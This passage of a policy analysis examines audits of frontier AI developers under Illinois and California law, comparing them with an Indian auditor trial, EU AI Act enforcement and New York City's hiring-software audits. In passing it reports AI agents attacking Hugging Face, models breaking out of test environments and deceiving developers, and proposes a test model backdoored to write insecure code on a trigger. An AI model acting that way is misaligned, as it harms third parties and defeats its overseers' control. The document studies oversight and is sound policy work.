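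The enacted text, as CalMatters reproduces it, bars registered auditors from:

- auditing a company if they have a relationship with it that would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
- auditing a system or control that they materially helped to design or run
- using anyone who, in the past 12 months, had a significant role at the company in the work under audit
- seeking or accepting a job with the company while taking part in the audit.

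An earlier draft of the law would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law has no such bar, so a tester could approve Larkfield's safeguards and apply for a job there days later. Licensed accountants satisfy all these independence rules if they comply with their own profession's standards. The state can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but complaints about accountants go to their licensing board.

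To register under AB 1405, an applicant supplies contact details, a description of up to 500 words, any certifications it holds and a written account of its methods. The law does not require the state to test whether the methods work. Registration therefore differs from accreditation, in which an outside body formally recognizes an auditor as competent. According to Citizen Portal, a California Chamber of Commerce representative told legislators that a registry without clear standards would encourage poor audits and "breed distrust".

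SB 813 comes closer to accreditation. By 1 January 2028, the same agency must publish criteria for designating an AI auditor as an independent verification organisation, though the law sets no deadline for the first designation. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) requires applicants to submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and requires the agency to consider their technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending a designation, taking into account misleading reports, poor records and security lapses.

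Under HB 797, Virginia is studying whether to license AI auditors. A licence could do more than California's register if applicants had to prove their competence.

Illinois audits begin on 1 January 2028, the day California's criteria are due and a year before California has to open its registry. So the first Illinois auditors will probably start work with neither a registration nor a designation. Illinois could still use California's criteria by stating in guidance that an auditor who meets them has shown competence.

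### Who chooses, who pays and who checks

The table compares these rules with the Gujarat trial and with the audits of US listed companies.

| System | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who checks the auditor's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The factory, at a price it negotiates | The regulator, which did little checking |
| Gujarat, new system | The researchers, at random | A central fund, at a set rate | Engineers who repeat 20% of the readings |
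| US listed companies | A committee of the company's board | The company | A public board that inspects some audits |
| Illinois | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | Nobody has a duty to |
| California, registered auditors | The client | The client | The state, if someone complains |
| California, designated organisations | The client | The client, at market rates | The state, under procedures it has yet to write |

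Illinois and California have banned the most blatant conflicts of interest, such as paying an auditor a bonus for a clean report. But developers in both states still choose and pay their auditors, and neither state requires anyone to repeat part of an audit. Their systems are therefore more like Gujarat's old system than its new one. California's AB 1, which is still only a bill, would have the state assign evaluators instead of letting developers choose them.

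The findings from Gujarat apply only imperfectly to AI auditing. Hundreds of factories there bought cheap audits from dozens of firms, few of which had a reputation to protect. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation may work better in a market with a few well-known auditors, but they add that recent US history shows reputation isn't enough. A specialist such as METR would lose much of its influence if people thought it was too lenient with developers, though it could also lose its access if developers thought it was too harsh.

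Some groups don't depend on that access. In the comments on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, someone from Redwood Research writes that losing official relationships with developers would be disappointing but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence. An organisation with other work and funders can risk writing a harsh report. Illinois could therefore ask auditors to disclose what share of their income comes from the developer they audit.

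### Rotation, pooled fees, re-audits and liability

**Rotation** prevents an auditor from becoming too close to a client, and a new auditor may find what the last one missed. But if Larkfield chooses each new auditor, it can use each change to find a more lenient one. Frequent changes are also expensive, because every new team must learn Larkfield's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where this learning is expensive. Illinois could require a single three-year appointment that Larkfield could not end early without the state's consent. The auditor could then write a harsh first report without losing the next two years' fees.

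**Pooled fees** would keep an auditor's pay from depending on what it reports. Illinois already divides the cost of running its scheme among the developers that file, so it could collect audit fees in the same way. If eight audits cost $2.2 million each, excluding developers' staff time, the pool would need $17.6 million a year. The state would also have to choose the auditors, because a developer that chose its own could still punish a harsh one. It could pick at random from auditors with the right skills and no serious conflict of interest involving that developer.

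A state that sets audit fees must set them high enough to cover the work. In Gujarat, auditors skipped measurements partly because the going price did not cover the cost of taking them. If Illinois paid $500,000 for work that costs $2.2 million, the auditor would probably do only a brief check, even if it wrote a long report.

**Re-audits** would make it harder to get away with careless work. Larkfield's auditor had 41 claims to check. Suppose a second team repeated the work on eight of them, chosen at random after the auditor had signed the report. If the auditor had approved five claims without checking them, the second team would pick at least one of the five about 68% of the time:

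1 − (33/41 × 32/40 × 31/39 × 30/38 × 29/37) ≈ 0.68

If the second team recognised the fault every time it picked such a claim, the auditor's expected loss from the soft report described earlier would rise from $200,000 to $6.8 million, compared with the $1.5 million it stood to lose by being harsh. If the second team worked 100 days, a fifth of the original auditor's 500, it would cost about $300,000 at $3,000 a day, or 9% of the estimated total cost of Larkfield's audit.

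The second team should re-check factual findings, such as test scores and the number of records in a log. Two honest auditors can disagree about whether Larkfield "substantially complied", so a different overall verdict would not prove that the first auditor was careless. Larkfield would also have to keep the version of the model that the first auditor tested. In Gujarat, half of the re-checks took place within ten days of the auditor's visit, but after a six-week delay at Larkfield, the second team could otherwise be testing a different model.

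**Liability** would let people harmed by a careless audit sue the auditor. The audit clause in the Illinois act sets no penalty for an auditor who does poor work. The threat of a lawsuit would encourage care, but lawsuits are slow. A French appeal court found TÜV negligent in 2021, 11 years after officials discovered the fraud. Lawsuits also work badly for very large harms, since an institute with $13 million could not pay for a $1 billion catastrophe. A wealthy firm might protect itself by refusing to give an opinion on anything difficult, as some auditors of online platforms did. A legislature could limit liability to negligence and dishonesty, cap the amount and require auditors to carry insurance. Insurers would then have their own reason to examine how auditors work.

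Re-audits look like the best first addition for Illinois. Developers could still choose their auditors, and the re-audits would produce evidence about whether those auditors are doing the work. If the second teams kept finding serious errors in the developers' favour, legislators would have a much stronger case for taking that choice away from developers.

### A small pool of experts

Strict independence rules could leave too few people to do the audits. Many people who can test a frontier model have worked for a developer, accepted its computing credits or collaborated with its researchers. Suppose there are eight developers and 40 people with the necessary skills, 24 of whom have worked for one of those developers. A rule that barred all 24 from every audit would leave 16. If each audit needs two people, that is just enough for eight audits at once, with nobody left for re-audits.

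The objection is sound against a lifetime ban but much weaker against rules like California's, which apply to a person's recent work at the company under audit. A former OpenAI engineer could audit Larkfield immediately and OpenAI after a year. Rules for individuals also do less damage than rules for whole firms, because a firm can replace one member of a team. If a tie is minor or hard to avoid, the auditor can disclose it and have a colleague without the tie review the work.

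The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) advises checking whether an assessment's level of independence suits its goals. An engineer who is friendly with Larkfield's staff might be the best person to look for a flaw the company wants to fix, but should not sign a public statement that the company kept its promises. A regulator could let conflicted experts advise on technical questions, as long as someone else reaches the conclusion.

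The Gujarat trial tested another approach: changing who assigns, pays and re-checks auditors. Auditors already in the market produced more accurate reports under these changes, and more of them volunteered than the trial needed. Because this approach doesn't disqualify any auditors, it may protect independence while keeping more experts available than a long list of banned relationships would.

A larger profession would also help. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes AI assurance, the wider work of checking AI systems, as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. Accountants and engineers have exams, supervised training and professional bodies that can expel them. AI auditors could start with separate qualifications for testing models, simulating attacks on networks and checking records.

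An exam would also have to test whether candidates can find problems in practice. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires an inspector sometimes changes what the inspector should find, then checks whether the inspector reports it. An accrediting body could do the same with a practice company. It might delete 400 requests from a review log, change the date on one test result and train a small model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a particular customer. Because the examiners would know every fault in advance, which they never can with Larkfield, they could count how many each team found. Illinois has a year to run such a test before the first audits begin.

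## What happens after an audit report

On 26 May 2028, Larkfield receives a signed report from its auditor, who concludes that the company did not substantially comply with the Illinois act, mainly because staff left up to 850 weapons-related requests unread. So far, only Larkfield and the auditor know this. The outcome depends on how much of the report officials can read, whether they can order Larkfield to fix the problem, and what consequences the company faces if it does nothing.

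### Publication and redaction

The Illinois General Assembly gave developers 30 days from receiving the report to publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy on their websites. They must also send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Larkfield has until 25 June. Because it releases a new version every six weeks, it may well launch another before any official reads about the backlog.

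The act requires faster reporting of critical safety incidents. Developers must report them within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Unread requests alone don't count as critical safety incidents. The definition covers deaths and injuries caused by stolen model weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that materially increases such a risk.

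Larkfield decides what to redact. It may remove material where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. For example, it could remove the phrases that trigger its weapons filter, because a criminal who knew them could get past it. It has no good ground for removing the number 850. It must describe and justify its redactions as far as it can without revealing the protected information.

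Nobody has a duty to check these redactions. The agency and the Attorney General can ask for access to the report, but the act allows Larkfield to redact their copy too. To read the full text, the Attorney General might have to sue Larkfield and demand it as evidence. Legislators could fix this by letting a few officials read the unredacted report on Larkfield's premises, just as the auditor read Larkfield's records there. The auditor could also state in the public version whether the redactions removed anything important to the conclusions, as the METR and Redwood investigators did in their report on OpenAI's agents.

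### Who can order a repair

The auditor may recommend that Larkfield hire more night reviewers. The Illinois act doesn't require Larkfield to follow the recommendation, or even to reply. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, which is stricter on this point, an online platform whose audit is not fully positive has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. Illinois could easily copy this rule, and the next year's auditor could then check whether Larkfield had done what it promised.

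The act also doesn't give any official the power to withdraw a model. The European Commission has that power, and its staff could read Larkfield's published report on the same day as everyone else. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists the relevant articles of the AI Act: 91 for demanding information, 92 for evaluating a model, 93 for ordering corrective measures and 101 for fines. The AI Act calls the measures in Article 93 requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one.

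| | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What officials receive | A redacted audit report | Documents they request, since the AI Act requires no yearly outside audit |
| Can they demand more? | No express right to the unredacted report | Yes, including access to the model |
| Can they order a repair? | No | Yes |
| Can they stop the model? | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Largest fine for Larkfield | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | $60 million |

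An Illinois audit could therefore have its greatest effect through the European Commission. If the Commission found that the unread requests posed a serious risk in Europe, it could tell Larkfield to clear the backlog or to restrict the model until the backlog was cleared.

### EU enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that the letters went to more than 30 companies, which the Commission did not name, and dealt mostly with safety and copyright. Such requests may precede a formal investigation.

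The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the break-ins by Anthropic's models soon drew closer attention. According to 高, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

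The AI Office judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient, and by mid-October it had sent both companies requests about security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models (Bot Mutiny, *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic*, 2026). In November it asked further questions, including how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and whether new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026). On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026).

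So far the Commission has asked questions but has not announced a fine or a restriction under these powers. Part of the difficulty is that no court has yet decided whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model, and many of the Act's duties begin only when a developer places a model on the EU market. The Commission's best argument that the Act does apply is probably Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as its use.

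Staff numbers also limit what the AI Office can do. Forty of its 140 staff work on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, and they had replies from more than 30 companies to read after the first round of letters alone. In the open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups and others ask the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about compute and test results. They also urge the Commission to use its full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

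Under draft procedural rules, the Commission would have five years to impose a fine, and any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years (Rijo, 2026, *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock*). The Commission took about two years to fine X €120 million under the Digital Services Act after opening formal proceedings in December 2023. Larkfield would release about 17 versions in that time. A fine that slow can still punish an old fault, but protecting people from a current one would require a quick order to restrict the model.

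### What the penalties cost

A large developer in Illinois that fails to file its disclosure statement, or to correct false information in it, can face a penalty of $1,000 a day. Other violations, including breaking the company's own safety framework, making misleading statements and failing to have the audit, carry larger penalties. Only the Attorney General can seek these larger penalties, through the courts. New York's maximum penalties match them, while California's maximum is $1 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

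| Maximum penalty | Amount | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of Larkfield's $2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, no disclosure statement for a year | $365,000 | 0.07% | 0.02% |
| Illinois, first violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| Illinois, each later violation | $3 million | 0.6% | 0.15% |
| EU | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | At least 3% | 3% |

The daily fine is small, but a developer that fails to register must also pay the fees it would have owed. If the annual fee were $375,000, as in the earlier example with eight filers, staying unregistered for a year could cost $740,000, about twice as much as filing.

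Larkfield could save money by skipping its audits. An annual audit would cost it an estimated $3.2 million, including its own staff's time, or $9.6 million over three years. If Illinois treated each missed audit as one violation, Larkfield would pay at most $1 million in the first year and $3 million in each of the next two, or $7 million in total. A well-known company would probably not risk the publicity, but the maximum penalty should at least exceed the cost of obeying the law.

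The size of the possible fine also affects whether Larkfield has a financial reason to fix the fault itself. Suppose proper night cover would take four reviewers at $150,000 a year each, or $600,000 in total. If Larkfield thought it had a 50% chance of paying a $1 million penalty, its expected cost would be $500,000, so leaving the desk empty would be cheaper. If the possible fine were $60 million, a 1% chance of paying it would have an expected cost of $600,000, the same as the reviewers.

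These sums assume that the backlog is a single violation, but the act doesn't explain how to count. The Illinois duty to follow a framework begins only on 1 January 2028, so suppose 200 of the unread requests came in after that date. If a court counted each one separately, the maximum would be $598 million:

$1 million + (199 × $3 million) = $598 million

A court might well reject that reading, since the penalty must reflect how severe the violation was. Still, the range from $1 million to $598 million makes it hard for either side to know what a settlement is worth.

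In September 2026, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with much higher penalties, of up to $250,000 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A violation that lasted a year could cost about $91 million, or 250 times the Illinois penalty for not filing.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144, the nearest precedent for the Illinois audit, suggests that detection matters more than the size of the fine. The city has enforced the law, which covers software that scores or ranks job applicants, since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it advances 30% of women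 and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no pass mark, so like the Illinois act, it relies on publication of the results.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues studied whether employers were following the law. Their 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, fewer than 5%. They found only 13 of the notices that employers must give applicants.

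The researchers couldn't tell how many of the other 373 employers were breaking the law. The law covers a tool only if its output substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and the city's rules interpret this narrowly. A tool is covered, for example, if its score counts for more than any other factor or overrules a conclusion based on other factors. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score too little weight for the law to apply, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. An outsider who finds no audit on an employer's website therefore can't tell whether the employer has no such software, interprets the rule in its own favor, or ignores it.

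Employers also have a reason to interpret it in their own favor. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant sue for discrimination, and an employer that considers itself exempt doesn't publish one.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on how the city enforced the law. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received two in about two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached the right department. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

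The fines start at $500 and rise to $1,500. Each day's use of an unaudited tool is a separate violation, so an employer could owe more than $500,000 a year for one tool. That is more than the Illinois penalty for not filing, but few employers seem to have worried about the fines.

Illinois avoids the worst of this problem because coverage depends on compute and revenue, and perhaps eight companies qualify. A missing audit would be easy to notice. But the state could still repeat the city's other mistake by checking only that a report exists. It would then miss a redaction that hides a failed test, just as the city missed the Comptroller's 17 cases. Someone at the agency has to read the reports and ask questions about them.

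### What a passed audit is worth in court

Suppose Larkfield passed its audit, and a person injured in an attack then sued the company. The attacker had asked Larkfield's model for help, and the filter had flagged the request, but nobody had read it. The injured person would normally have to prove that Larkfield failed to take reasonable care.

An early draft of California's SB 813 would have made that harder. According to the bill history from CalMatters, it would have given a developer a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care if its model was certified by a designated private body when the injury occurred. The court would have assumed that Larkfield was careful unless the injured person showed otherwise, and most of the evidence needed to show this would have been in Larkfield's own logs.

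This protection could have been worth far more than an audit costs. If it cut the chance of losing a $100 million lawsuit from 40% to 15%, it would save Larkfield an expected $25 million. California's scheme is voluntary, and savings that large would have been a strong incentive to seek certification. But they would also have been a strong incentive to find a lenient certifier, and the injured person would have borne the loss from any mistake.

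Under the enacted text, which GovBuddy reproduces, an audit done to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The jury can hear that Larkfield passed and also hear about the unread request. A company is not liable merely because it failed to meet a standard. The clause refers to "the fact that an audit has been performed", so Larkfield could mention even an audit it had failed, though the other side would then surely bring up the findings. While auditors lack agreed methods, this rule is better than the presumption, because a jury can give much more weight to a thorough audit of the right version than to a brief check of an old one.

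Illinois has no special rule about audits as evidence. Its act leaves existing duties and remedies in place but gives victims no right to sue over a violation of the act itself. They could still sue for negligence and use the published report to show what Larkfield knew and when.

This gives Larkfield another reason to want a mild report. US law deals with a similar problem in air accidents by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on probable cause from lawsuits for damages, although courts can admit its investigators' factual reports. A similar rule for AI audits would encourage candour, but could deprive victims of their best evidence. A legislature could instead protect only the auditor's recommendations and let courts use the facts.

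### Customers, insurers, investors and employees

Customers can punish Larkfield faster than a court can. If customers who provide 1% of its revenue left after reading the summary, Larkfield would lose $20 million a year, 20 times the maximum penalty for a first violation. A large customer could require Larkfield by contract to disclose critical findings within a week and fix them by an agreed date. The customer could also ask for the unredacted report under a confidentiality agreement, which would show it more than Illinois officials are entitled to see.

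An insurer could do the same before setting a premium. But an insurer that caps its cover at $50 million has no financial reason to care whether an accident causes $60 million or $6 billion in damage. Customers care most about outages and leaked data. Both would press Larkfield to fix the faults that threaten them, but would have less reason to worry about an attack on anyone else.

Investors have more at stake. If Larkfield were worth $40 billion, a 1% fall in its value would cost its owners $400 million. But investors can react only to what they learn, and a summary that mentions "opportunities to strengthen review procedures" might not alarm anyone. The ban on misleading statements helps, because a summary that hid the auditor's main conclusion could violate it.

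Employees may know whether Larkfield has fixed the fault. The Illinois act protects staff responsible for handling critical safety risks when they report violations or serious dangers to the state. Large developers must also give these staff an anonymous internal reporting channel, update them monthly on any investigation, and normally share the reports with directors every quarter. Whether the act protects a night reviewer may depend on the job description. According to Mätzler, the EU's AI Office has opened separate channels for whistleblowers, for complaints, and for companies that build on general-purpose models.

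### One audit for several authorities

If the pending proposals became law, Larkfield could soon face a yearly audit in Illinois, questions from the EU, evaluators from California and two federal audits a year. Much of the work would overlap, since each authority would want to know who can copy the weights. Mutual recognition would let one authority accept an audit done for another.

Medical device regulators already share audit reports. Under the Medical Device Single Audit Program, one audit of a manufacturer can serve the authorities of Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States, and each authority decides how to respond. AI authorities could likewise share the evidence on Larkfield's review log, even if Illinois used it to judge whether the company had kept its promise and the EU used it to judge whether the promise was good enough.

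To share an audit, authorities would have to agree on the period, the model versions and the level of assurance. They would also lose some protection against mistakes. If three auditors worked independently and each had a 20% chance of missing a fault, all three would miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). A single shared audit would miss it 20% of the time. Authorities could use part of the savings to have a second team repeat some of the work.

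Under California's SB 813, the state must accept existing audits that meet the bill's requirements, as far as practicable. Illinois accepts equivalent rules only from the federal government. Its agency must designate any federal law, regulation or guidance whose catastrophic-risk rules are substantially equivalent to the Illinois act's, whose incident-reporting rules are at least as strict, and which requires independent audits of both. A developer that declares it will follow the designated rule counts as complying with the Illinois act to the extent that it meets the federal standard, and violates the act if it breaks the federal rule.

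No current federal rule appears to qualify. The White House's June 2026 order set up a voluntary scheme with no audit. Latham & Watkins notes that a later federal framework could qualify if it covered audits, incident reporting and risk assessment. An EU review or a California audit would not count under this clause, although an Illinois auditor could still use the evidence from either. Within Illinois, Larkfield faces only one set of rules, because the act prohibits cities and counties from regulating frontier models.

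### The prospect of federal pre-emption

Congress could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws, but it has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A presidential order can't repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution.

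Illinois passed its act despite the administration's strong opposition to state rules for AI developers, as Levi and colleagues note. According to Capitol News Illinois, Governor JB Pritzker said when he signed it that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but had been unwilling to do so.

The draft Great American AI Act would block state laws for three years and require two outside audits a year, so Larkfield could face more auditing than Illinois requires. A law that blocked state laws without a federal replacement would leave the United States with no mandatory yearly audit. Congress could instead set a national minimum and let states go further. Companies would lose some of the simplicity they want, but Illinois could still make up for a weak federal rule.

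Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. That probably makes pre-emption without new federal duties less likely, though a deal that combines pre-emption with new duties is still possible. Larkfield needs an auditor by early 2028, so it can't wait for Congress to decide. It could ask the auditor to organise the evidence by subject instead of by statute, so that a federal auditor could reuse most of it if Congress changed the rules.
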